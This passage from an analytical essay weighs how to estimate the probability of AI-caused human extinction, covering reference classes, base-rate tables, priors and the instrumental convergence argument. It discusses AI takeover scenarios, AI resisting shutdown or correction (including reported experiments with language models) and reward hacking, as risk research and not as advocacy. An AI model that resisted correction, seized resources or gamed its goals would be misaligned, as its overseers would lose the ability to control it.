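Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every account of what probability is, not just those that define it as a frequency, either runs into this problem or gives no guidance. If a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, someone must say which features of Alfred's situation make up the set-up. If it is the proportion of equally possible cases in which the outcome happens, someone must say how to divide up the cases. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, the answer depends on which evidence is included. A subjectivist, for whom probabilities are credences, can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's credences be consistent with one another, but then 10% and 99% are equally acceptable for Alfred. A subjectivist who adds that credences should follow known frequencies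 has to choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to a condition. A 10% chance given that someone is a scout does not contradict a 33% chance given that someone is Canadian. This resolves the logical puzzle, but a person deciding whether to sue Alfred still needs one number. According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), the real difficulty, on any interpretation of probability, is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's credences.

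The usual remedy, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has good statistics. An insurer does something like this when it estimates Alice's chance of dying within a year by grouping her with past customers of similar age, weight and health. A group of people identical to Alice would be empty, so the insurer has to ignore some differences, and it has a lot of freedom over which ones. The narrowest class for superhuman AI is also empty.

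Another approach is to average over several classes, which requires choosing weights and an averaging method. One can also build a causal model, keeping the features that produce the outcome and ignoring the rest. This is why an insurer asks whether Alice smokes but not which day of the week she was born. But Roth and Tolbert point out that people still have to check such a model against data, and that two models that group people differently may predict the data equally well.

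### Base rates for AI

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried these remedies on AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and the document considers a superhuman version. Freitas-Groff gathered the comparisons that people commonly make and estimated, from each, the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction. These are the estimates for its first fifty years:

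| Reference class | Lowest entry | Highest entry | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Current AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

(Both means are weighted. For current AI systems the geometric mean is the larger only because Freitas-Groff replaced the zeros before calculating it.)

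Freitas-Groff concludes that the prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the reference classes. Freitas-Groff describes the document as rough and encourages readers to treat these figures as a starting point and adjust them.

The lowest estimates come from treating AI as one more thing that people say could wipe out humanity. This class contains threats whose estimates have some empirical basis, such as asteroids, exploding stars and engineered pandemics. The highest estimate is for bioterrorism, with a chance of about 1 in 90,000 per year that an attack kills everyone. A good argument for using this class is that extinction requires nearly everybody to die at around the same time, which is hard to bring about by any means. But Freitas-Groff expects the figures to be too low for AI, because a system that pursues goals, unlike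 an asteroid, could go after survivors.

If advanced AI is compared with defective products, the base rate depends almost entirely on what counts as a defect. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years of production, and 8.2% for a fault that could kill someone. The chance that a defect in a given car component kills the owner is about 3 in a billion. It's not obvious which of these figures corresponds to an AI catastrophe. The recall rate also depends on how strict a society is about defects, so it can rise even as cars get safer.

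Current AI is among the least useful comparisons for estimating the chance that future AI causes extinction, although it sounds like the most literal one. Few of the AI incidents on record had killed anyone, so Freitas-Groff had to extrapolate from a handful of deaths to estimate the chance of an incident that kills eight billion people. The extrapolation used several standard curves, none of which passed a test of fit.

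Governments and companies are another possible comparison, since they combine many minds and are arguably already superhuman intelligences. Freitas-Groff uses them only to estimate how much of humanity's resources an AI would control. US government spending equals about 44% of GDP, and corporations hold about 54% of the world's assets. Across all the reference classes relevant to control, the mean estimates are 16% to 26%, far higher than the means for extinction. The answer again depends on the choice of outcome. Freitas-Groff considered counting the disappearance of indigenous peoples, for instance through the projected loss of 90% of minority languages, as a kind of extinction, but left it out because much of it is assimilation.

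### One class, three answers

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the comparison with the arrival of a more capable species. About half of all megafauna (large animal) species died out after humans reached them. If superhuman AI is to humanity what humans were to those species, the prior for human extinction is 50%.

This treats humans as the only example of an intelligent newcomer. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, all intelligent by animal standards, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The rate averages 6.25% across the eight species and 0.11% across roughly 450 species of primate.

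This is close to the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the medians were 20% and 0.12%. A concerned participant and a sceptic could end up that far apart because only one of them includes lemurs in the comparison, even if they agree that AI is like a newly arrived intelligent species and agree on every fact about the fossil record.

The estimated risk also depends on which species humanity is compared with. Humanity might be more like a typical mammal than a mammoth, and about 16% of mammal species are projected to go extinct over the next century. Or it might be like a bird on an island where people have introduced a new mammal, which adds about 0.6% to the bird's extinction risk if the mammal is a predator and nothing if it is a plant-eater.

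The comparison with humans also depends on how time is measured. Humans caused hardly any extinctions in their first fifty years as a species, which suggests a fifty-year risk near zero. But an AI might do far more thinking in fifty years than early humans did. Freitas-Groff therefore gives half the weight to time measured in ordinary years and half to time measured in computations. By the second measure, fifty years is long enough for an AI to match everything humans have done to other species. Different assumptions about how to measure time may partly explain why the collaboration's two groups were four centuries apart on when AI would displace humans.

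### How to average the classes

Freitas-Groff's weighted average over all the classes is 3.75% with arithmetic means and 0.032% with geometric means. The two results differ by a factor of more than 100, even though they use the same underlying estimates.

The two classes that get the most weight show why. Their mean estimates are 6.69% for a new species and 0.0054% for known threats. The arithmetic mean of these is about 3.3%, half the larger number, and it would hardly change if the smaller one were a thousand times smaller. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product. The odds are about 0.0717 and 0.000054, so their geometric mean is about 0.002, which is a probability of 0.2%. If the smaller number were a thousand times smaller, this result would fall by a factor of about 32.

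Either average can be reasonable, depending on how a person thinks about the reference classes. If they think one class is the right guide but don't know which, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the estimates, weighted by the chance that each class is right. If they think of each class as a noisy measurement of the same quantity, with errors as likely to be a factor of ten too high as a factor of ten too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. I suspect few people who quote a prior for AI risk have decided which of these they believe.

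Weights also have a large effect. With arithmetic averaging, someone who puts 90% of the weight on the species comparison and 10% on known threats gets 6.0%, and someone with the opposite weights gets 0.67%. To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, a person would have to give the species comparison less than 2% of the weight. Giving it so little weight is a fairly confident rejection of the analogy, and a sceptic who uses this method should be able to justify it.

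### What a clean record is worth

Many people find it most natural to compare AI with earlier inventions, none of which has caused human extinction. A record of zero extinctions from *n* inventions is compatible with a nonzero risk, and statisticians have a standard way to estimate that risk from the record.

Let *q* be the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. Before looking at any inventions, one spreads one's credence over the possible values of *q*. Freitas-Groff uses a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5), or the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to

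*q*^(−1/2) × (1 − *q*)^(−1/2).

If inventions are independent and share the same *q*, the chance that *n* of them pass without a catastrophe is (1 − *q*)^*n*. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution is proportional to the product of the two:

*q*^(−1/2) × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1/2).

This is another Beta distribution, Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5). The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the estimated chance of extinction from the next threatening invention is

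0.5/(*n* + 1).

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of *q* as equally likely, the same steps give 1/(*n* + 2), which is nearly twice as high when *n* is large. A run of *n* safe inventions would be surprising, with only a 1% chance of happening, if (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.01, which means that *q* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

| Safe inventions so far (*n*) | Estimate with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Estimate with a uniform prior | Rate that would make the record a 1% fluke |
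|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 48% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The first three rows correspond roughly to Freitas-Groff's own estimates. Freitas-Groff started with a list of historic inventions and picked out those that an observer at the time might plausibly have feared would end humanity. Grouping similar inventions into categories gives about nine cases, while counting each invention separately gives about 81 and lowers the estimate by a factor of eight. Someone who thinks that only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens were serious candidates would use *n* = 2 and get an estimate of 17%.

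The prior matters as much as the count. For a general Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the estimate after *n* safe inventions is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). When *n* is large, this is nearly proportional to *a*, which stays fixed as safe inventions accumulate. A person who starts with Beta(0.01, 1), an initial estimate of about 1%, reaches 0.1% after nine safe inventions, one-fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's estimate from the same record. Freitas-Groff recommends treating the figures from this class as something like an upper bound, because the prior behind them starts at 50% and ignores everything else people know, including that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

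A record of nine safe categories of invention gives some reassurance, but much less than people tend to assume. Even if each category had carried a 10% risk, the chance of all nine turning out safe would be about 39% (0.9^9).

### The comparison with electricity

The best-developed case for comparing AI with earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies change the world only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to them, which takes decades.

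Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened a central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little. The gains came later, when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by trial and error.

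Narayanan and Kapoor see similar limits on AI. They looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts what will happen to people in order to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers could not let them learn by trial and error on the road, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved its use.

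If this is the right comparison, dangerous uses of AI should also spread slowly, and people should have time to notice problems and regulate. The essay gives no probability of catastrophe and argues against basing policy on such numbers.

The comparison assumes that an invention has its impact only through human decisions. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around the electric motor, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the equivalent redesign itself. The comparison also assumes that harm comes from deployment rather than development, as Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly. If a system could do serious damage from inside the laboratory that built it, the forty-year wait for electrified factories would be a poor guide to how long people have to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, where a government might accept the risks of moving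 fast.

### The comparison with a new species

People who worry about AI often point out, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in *Superintelligence*, that gorillas are stronger than humans but their fate now depends on what humans do. Humans have this power because of their brains, so if machines come to have better brains, the fate of humans may depend on the machines.

The comparison is strongest as an account of how extinction can happen without malice. People did not intend to wipe out most of the species they drove to extinction. They hunted, cleared land and brought other animals with them, and paid little attention to what lived there. Freitas-Groff answers the objection that an AI would not hunt or spread disease by arguing that these are ways of expanding into an environment without regard for its inhabitants. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts the same behaviour from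 any capable agent that needs resources, so the record of animal extinctions is a partial test of the theory.

The gorilla comparison assumes that AI will act for itself, with goals that its owners do not control. It also leaves out a big difference, since gorillas did not design humans and had no chance to test them first.

A further assumption is that intelligence gave humans their power. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's objection that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Perhaps power depends on crossing some threshold that only humans have crossed, such as language or the ability to build up knowledge over generations. That would be a reason to leave the other apes out of the reference class, provided that AI is also past the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute human power to technology, because modern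 humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful. On this view, AI is another tool that makes people powerful, and the relevant comparison is between an AI and people assisted by AI.

The two comparisons don't directly contradict each other, because the history of electricity is about how long a technology takes to change an economy, while the history of megafauna is about what happens to the weaker party once a stronger one arrives. A person could accept both and expect several quiet decades followed by a disaster.

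### Reference class tennis

The argument about whether to reason from past cases is older than the dispute about AI risk. An *outside view* estimates what will happen from what happened in similar cases, while an *inside view* reasons from the details of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that outside views usually give more realistic forecasts. Experiments on everyday planning support this claim. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

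Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who regards it as extremely dangerous, were already arguing in 2005 about whether this lesson applies to AI. Yudkowsky said that AI has no outside view because nothing in the past is similar enough. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested collecting predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything else, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had chosen this class after the question had been raised, with a good idea of what it would show, and asked why one should not use predictions made by people whose names end in N. Hanson accepted that discarding data because of the conclusion it supports causes bias, but argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement.

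Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gave the problem its popular name, "reference class tennis". One participant on the forum LessWrong had put the arrival of superhuman AI in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which have a success rate of zero. Hanson had grouped it with the beginnings of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have replied with the origin of life and the origin of human design, which suggest that nothing will go on as before. Whichever of these outcomes occurs, people will be able to say afterwards that AI was similar to the matching class all along.

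Yudkowsky accepts outside views only when the new case resembles past cases as closely as they resemble each other. If a student who always finishes essays a day before the deadline promises to finish the next one eight days early, the student's record is a better guide than the promise, because the new essay is much like the earlier ones. When the new case is less similar, what people call an outside view is only an analogy. Yudkowsky would then rather reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be vague.

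The test is useful, but its result depends on the question. Electricity, computers and the internet differ from each other, and the chatbots of 2024 arguably differed from the internet no more than the internet did from electricity. The comparison looks fair for predicting how quickly offices would adopt those chatbots. A system that outperforms every human and pursues its own goals differs much more from all three technologies. It also differs much more from any animal than one animal does from another.

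Reasoning about causes doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. In a reply to the 2010 post, Hanson said that inside and outside views differ in degree, depending on how well grounded a person's abstractions are. "Intelligence" and "self-improvement" are also abstractions, and they group past cases in their own way. Hanson suggested looking at the track record of people who had used them to make predictions.

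Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks people should stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo found that people also used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, averaging several methods, or feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He estimates that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence from essays and Christmas shopping doesn't support these other methods, but sharing a name with reference class forecasting makes them seem more credible. He recommends that people name the method they are using, so that others can at least ask which class they chose and why. Yudkowsky predicted that people would relabel the same habits as "reference class forecasting".

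Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range, and comparing the classes shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The last point seems right to me, and it's the main reason to compare them. The argument from the spread is weaker. A range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 includes the median sceptic's estimate and stops just short of the median concerned participant's, so it hardly narrows their dispute. It does count against more extreme positions, such as near certainty of doom or a risk of one in a billion.

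### What a choice of class can be criticised for

Some criticisms of a reference class are empirical, because the class may contain factual errors. For example, the count of megafauna killed by humans may be too high if a changing climate killed many of them. Better archaeology would then change the base rate.

A claim that some feature makes a class relevant is a causal claim, and it is usually testable. If greater intelligence makes newcomers deadly, introduced mammals should endanger island birds roughly in proportion to their intelligence. But predators have been found to raise the risk while plant-eaters do not, which suggests that diet matters more. This is weak evidence against a simple version of the species comparison, although a defender could reply that an AI competing for land and energy would be more like a predator than a plant-eater.

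Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making a prediction that could count against their own comparison. They think people are already close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast geopolitical events, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters at this. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 professionals had been 20 points ahead. We would expect a tie if both had reached the same ceiling, but also, for a short time, if AI were overtaking the professionals. The next few rounds should help show which is happening. If AI pulls well ahead, that will weaken one reason for thinking of it as an ordinary tool.

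People can also criticise how someone chose a class. Yudkowsky, for example, objects to choosing a class with the answer in mind. Another complaint is that a person uses broad classes for AI and narrow ones for everything else. Such criticism can show that a person has given no good reason for an estimate, but a class picked for bad reasons may still be the right one.

The remaining question is how much each resemblance should count when a new case combines features that never occurred together before. Roth and Tolbert show why data cannot settle this for a single case, and how much easier it is to resolve disagreements across many cases. If two models predict which patients will return to hospital and disagree about many of them, researchers can take the patients for whom the first model's prediction is clearly higher and count how many come back. The two models cannot both be right about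 that group, so at least one needs correcting, and repeating the process removes most of the disagreement. Nobody can do this with the arrival of superhuman AI, because it will happen at most once.

Researchers could, though, test a person's general rule for choosing reference classes by applying it to hundreds of other questions and scoring the forecasts. This would be worth doing, and a sceptic whose rule did well would have earned some trust. Yet a rule that works for elections and recessions might fail for inventions that have no precedent. Its record is evidence about AI only if questions about AI are enough like the test questions. Some philosophers would say that facts about AI itself decide whether they are, but anyone who uses the record still has to choose a reference class again.

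## How much weight should a theoretical argument carry before there are data?

Some concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, such as Wesley, preferred to argue about AI directly rather than rely on past cases. The best-known direct argument uses instrumental convergence to reach an alarming conclusion about machines that nobody has built, and people disagree about how much such an argument should change anyone's mind.

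### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument that AI poses an existential risk before assessing some popular objections. The argument starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. An AI might likewise pursue what its makers specified instead of what they meant. The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that whatever its goal, an AI will achieve more if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and has more resources. So if people notice the mistake and try to shut the AI down or change its goal, it has a reason to resist. If it is also far more intelligent than they are, perhaps because it has repeatedly improved its own design, it will probably succeed.

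Some of these steps have more observation behind them than others:

| Step | What people have observed | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that pursues goals and outperforms people | Companies are trying, at enormous expense | They will succeed |
| Its goals differ from what people want | Simple game-playing programs find unintended shortcuts | Far more capable systems will have the same fault |
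| Survival and resources help with almost any goal | People with very different aims all find money useful | The same is true of the goals an AI might have |
| The AI resists correction | Some language models have done so in experiments | Capable systems will do so when it matters |
| The AI wins | Programs beat people at chess and other games | The advantage carries over to the whole world |
| People die or lose control for good | Many animal species died out after humans arrived | An AI would have as little regard for people |

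On the first step, *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said they intend to build AI at or above human level. Their statements are good evidence of what they want, but weaker evidence that they will succeed.

The step about survival and resources is the most distinctive, and a simple count shows why people find it convincing. Suppose an AI can either accept a shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten, even if it has no hostility to people and places no special value on survival.

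Participants in the collaboration argued at length about this step, and Rosenberg and colleagues reproduce some of the exchanges. Eve, a sceptic, shared an essay whose author thought the argument fitted an older idea of AI, in which a program searches for the highest-scoring plan, much as a chess program does. Modern engineers build limits into the score. They might reward a machine for making plenty of paperclips quickly and with few resources, and let the reward level off. Such a machine might steal or ignore safety rules, but it would gain nothing by taking over the world. Wesley answered with mathematical work by the researcher Alex Turner, which extends the counting argument to many kinds of agent, including some with limited goals. He also thought petty theft and seizing control of the world might differ only in how powerful the machine is.

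The count assumes that an AI gets its goal roughly at random from all possible goals, but developers select goals through training. If training makes it 95% likely that a system's favourite outcome is to shut down when asked, the number of alternatives no longer matters. Some sceptics expected AI to absorb human values because it learns from human writing. Stella, who is concerned about AI risk, replied that a system can imitate people without sharing their motives, just as a person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like it. The theory therefore gives a strong reason to worry about a typical possible goal, but a much weaker reason to worry about the goals that training produces.

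### Default success and default failure

Teshi, another concerned participant, noticed that the two groups were multiplying probabilities to estimate opposite outcomes. Sceptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, estimate the chance of each item and multiply. Teshi called this *default-success* reasoning, because humanity survives unless the whole list comes true. Concerned participants tended to list what must go right for humanity to survive, which Teshi called *default-failure* reasoning.

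Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is 0.6^5, or 7.8%. Now suppose survival requires three things to go right, each with a 60% chance. The chance of survival is 0.6^3, or 21.6%, so the chance of catastrophe is 78.4%. A person who is unsure about every step and guesses 60% for each can end up with either figure, depending on which list they wrote.

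The two estimates can't both be right, and anyone can check their own by writing both lists. Accepting a 7.8% chance of catastrophe means giving the three conditions for survival a combined chance of 92.2%, or about 97% each, while accepting a 78.4% chance means giving each of the five steps to catastrophe about 95%. If those numbers seem absurd, at least one of the lists needs revising.

Wesley tried to explain the disagreement to Blake, a sceptic, by describing a car with a stuck accelerator. The driver has steered well so far, but the car keeps getting faster. Wesley expects a crash without knowing exactly how it will happen, and thinks continued control needs explaining. Blake accepted the analogy up to a point, but thought that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash within one particular tenth of a mile, so a disaster at that particular time was what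 needed explaining.

Multiplying is only as good as the list, and it often goes wrong because the steps depend on each other. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which any of four things could save humanity: a technical barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful (T), society halts the research (C), the AI's goals turn out to be safe (A), or people detect and disable dangerous systems (O). Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is

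P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose each of four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. But very rapid progress in AI might strain all of them at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such progress, and that each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is now 33%.

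Dependence can also make a catastrophe less likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out that the more powerful an AI is, the less it needs to exterminate people, while a weaker AI has more reason to try and less chance of succeeding. Suppose a strong AI and a weak AI are equally likely. The strong one has a 90% chance of being able to exterminate humanity and a 10% chance of wanting to, and these figures are reversed for the weak one. Ability and motive each have a 50% chance overall, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives 25%, but the correct answer is 9%, because each AI has a 9% chance of having both.

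Lists also leave out alternative routes. If there were five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 7.8% chance, the chance that at least one occurred would be 33%. Lists of what must go right likewise leave out other routes to a good outcome. Wesley thought humanity had about even odds even if nobody solved the two technical problems Wesley considered central, because people might just get lucky. If the same were true whenever the three-item list failed, the 78.4% chance of catastrophe would fall to 39.2%.

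Finally, a person can make almost any conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument for it into enough steps. A sceptic who splits each of the five steps in two, and still assigns 60% to each of the ten, gets 0.6% instead of 7.8%.

### How to measure the weight of an argument

The likelihood ratio works for arguments as well as for laboratory results. Here the observation is that one has met an argument this persuasive, and its weight is

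P(meeting an argument this persuasive | the conclusion is true) / P(meeting an argument this persuasive | the conclusion is false).

If a true conclusion would almost certainly attract a good argument, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the argument's weight depends on how often false conclusions of the same kind attract arguments that are just as good. If one in three do, the ratio is about 3, which raises a credence of 1% to about 3%. If only one in thirty do, the ratio is about 30, and the credence rises from 1% to about 23%.

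To move someone from the median sceptic's 0.12% to the median concerned participant's 20%, an argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 208, meaning that an argument that good would be about 208 times as likely to exist if its conclusion were true as if it were false. At most one false conclusion in 208 could then have an equally good argument for it. Mathematical proofs easily meet this standard, because false theorems almost never have proofs that survive expert checking. Philosophical arguments mostly don't, since they have persuaded able people of contradictory conclusions for centuries. This gives some support to Blake's view that theory deserves trust mainly when it rests on something like mathematics.

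The weight also depends on how an argument reached the reader. Suppose each attempt to argue for a false conclusion has a 1% chance of producing a persuasive argument. If a hundred people try independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. A reader who hears only the best attempt should give it a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6. With a single attempt, the ratio could have been as high as 100.

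Nobody has a catalogue of persuasive arguments for false conclusions, so these ratios are guesses, but the measure makes clear what people are guessing about. Someone who gives no weight to theoretical arguments for AI risk is assuming that a false alarm is as likely as a real danger to have arguments this good behind it. That is a strong assumption, and few sceptics defend it explicitly.

### Why sceptics give theory a low weight

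The sceptics' case, which Stella summarised from the other side, gives three reasons for expecting the ratio to be small. The first is selection. People who worry about AI are more likely to spend years thinking of reasons to worry, and the most persuasive reasons spread furthest. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Medieval theologians produced many proofs of God's existence, partly because the people who cared most about the question already believed in God.

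Vague concepts can also make an invalid argument look valid, because a word such as "goal" can change its meaning partway through. A chess program has a goal in the sense that it picks moves that tend to win, but it doesn't follow that it would try to stop anyone from switching it off.

The remaining reason to give theoretical arguments little weight is their poor record. In January 2026, *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* made this complaint about stories and improvised forecasting models. It describes city politicians who adjust a railway's predicted passenger numbers until the budget supports what they already wanted. If a politician can produce an encouraging spreadsheet for good and bad railways alike, the spreadsheet has a likelihood ratio of 1. The author also recalls a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which a king threatens to execute alchemists unless they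 make gold. The author first took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which companies had promised and could not deliver, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making AI safe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nothing could refute such stories.

These are good reasons to give stories very little weight. They are weaker reasons to discount the argument from survival and resources, because its steps are explicit and people can challenge them one at a time, as Eve did.

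Defenders of theory can point to cases where it was right before anyone could check. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, a question no safe experiment could have settled. But they were using equations that had already passed many laboratory tests. Even with that advantage, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Work on AI risk has neither observations nor mathematics that clearly captures the problem, according to a researcher Blake quoted.

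Another reply is that the sceptics have a theory too. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a spokesperson for a pyramid scheme urges people to ignore abstract predictions and look at the facts: everyone who invested has received 144% of their money two years later. Expecting this to continue also assumes that whatever produced the earlier payments will keep producing them. Expecting AI to remain controllable because earlier technologies did requires a similar assumption.

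The pyramid scheme example is a little too convenient, because a suspicious investor can rely on a long record of collapsed schemes, plus some arithmetic about where the money must come from. The example shows that a good theory can beat a simple extrapolation, but not that the theory of AI risk is that good. Calling both sides' assumptions theories also doesn't make them equally reliable.

### "But AI is different"

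AgentMa (2026) argues in *But AI is Different* that the case for AI risk depends mostly on one premise, that AI will be too different for precedents to apply. Someone gives this reply whenever a sceptic cites a precedent. If the sceptic points out that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that a superintelligence will be more capable and more alien than any human captive. If the sceptic says that humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly optimise anything, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find ways to do so. If the sceptic says that shortages of computing power limit how fast AI can improve itself, the reply is that a smarter AI will get round them.

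AgentMa calls this premise self-sealing, because one can always imagine a system powerful enough to invalidate the comparison. AgentMa thinks the premise, rather than any fact, explains why well-informed people give estimates as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, AgentMa adds, so deductions about a machine nobody has seen should be even less reliable. The post also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, which debated intensely but missed what later proved most relevant to economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange.

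One reader, Vivek S, replied that history is a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it can automate all human cognitive work. Electricity and television didn't automate all such work, but there was never a clear way they could have. On whether powerful AI will disempower humanity, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual reasoning and recommends humility in both directions. This seems a fair answer to the complaint that the premise is philosophical, although even the best available method can deserve little confidence.

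The comparison with historians is only a limited objection, because explaining an outcome can be harder than predicting one. To explain the end of slavery, historians have to judge how much each of many causes contributed. A beginner, for example, can confidently predict losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing any of the moves.

The claim that no observation can change confidence in the premise is also too strong. The median concerned participant in the collaboration would lower their estimate from 25% to 22.8% if evaluators had not found the abilities in the METR question by 2030, and to 23.1% if AI never became a hundred times more efficient at a major task within a month. These changes are small, as AgentMa would expect. But the concerned participants mostly doubted that either event would happen by then, so they would learn little if it didn't.

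This premise alone also probably doesn't produce the spread in estimates. If AI is too different from electricity for the comparison to work, that removes one reason for an estimate of 0.1% but gives no reason for 20%. Dean, a sceptic, thought that general AI would differ greatly from the narrow programs in the paperclip story, and expected the difference to make it safer. Wesley drew the more modest conclusion that conflicting reference classes should make people doubt very confident starting points. To argue from there to a high estimate, someone has to say how AI differs and why that difference is dangerous. That is a more specific claim, and other people can look for evidence against it.

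### The case from Hume

Some critics of AI risk arguments draw on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that people learn what causes what only through experience. Someone who had never come across water could examine it closely and still not work out that it would drown them. By the same reasoning, nobody can discover what a superintelligent machine would do by analysing the concept of intelligence. The critics add that societies develop in ways too complex for anyone to foresee. They think people should hold their views about AI's safety less firmly and put more effort into experiments on real systems, and they cite Anthropic's experimental approach to safety as a good example. They do not conclude that AI is safe.

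This is sensible advice about research, but it is seriously flawed as an argument for low estimates. Hume also argued that experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. If his reasoning is applied strictly, it undermines the sceptic's extrapolation from earlier technologies as much as the theorist's deductions. A looser reading requires only that beliefs have some basis in experience, and worries about AI have some, since they draw on the behaviour of animals, companies and existing AI systems. The principle does not specify how much experience is enough, or how similar it has to be.

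Greater uncertainty should also raise very low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and then decides that they understand the subject poorly has far more room to move up than down.

Another difficulty with the recommendation to wait for experience is that people can gain experience of more powerful AI only by building it. One reader who agreed with the Humean case accepted this, and suggested that the race between AI companies improves humanity's chances by producing data sooner. That would be true if the first dangerous systems were weak enough for people to survive them and learn from them. The theoretical argument is partly about whether they will be that weak.

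### Predictions that people have been able to test

Parts of the theory have now been tested. It predicted that systems would exploit any gap between what their designers measure and what those designers want, and this has happened often. Eve, a sceptic, said it happens all the time. In video games, programs find unintended shortcuts or stay still because they aren't penalised for it. But Dean thought such cases show systems performing badly, not becoming dangerously good at achieving their goals. The prediction was correct, but it is much stronger evidence that goals are hard to specify than that a mistake would be catastrophic.

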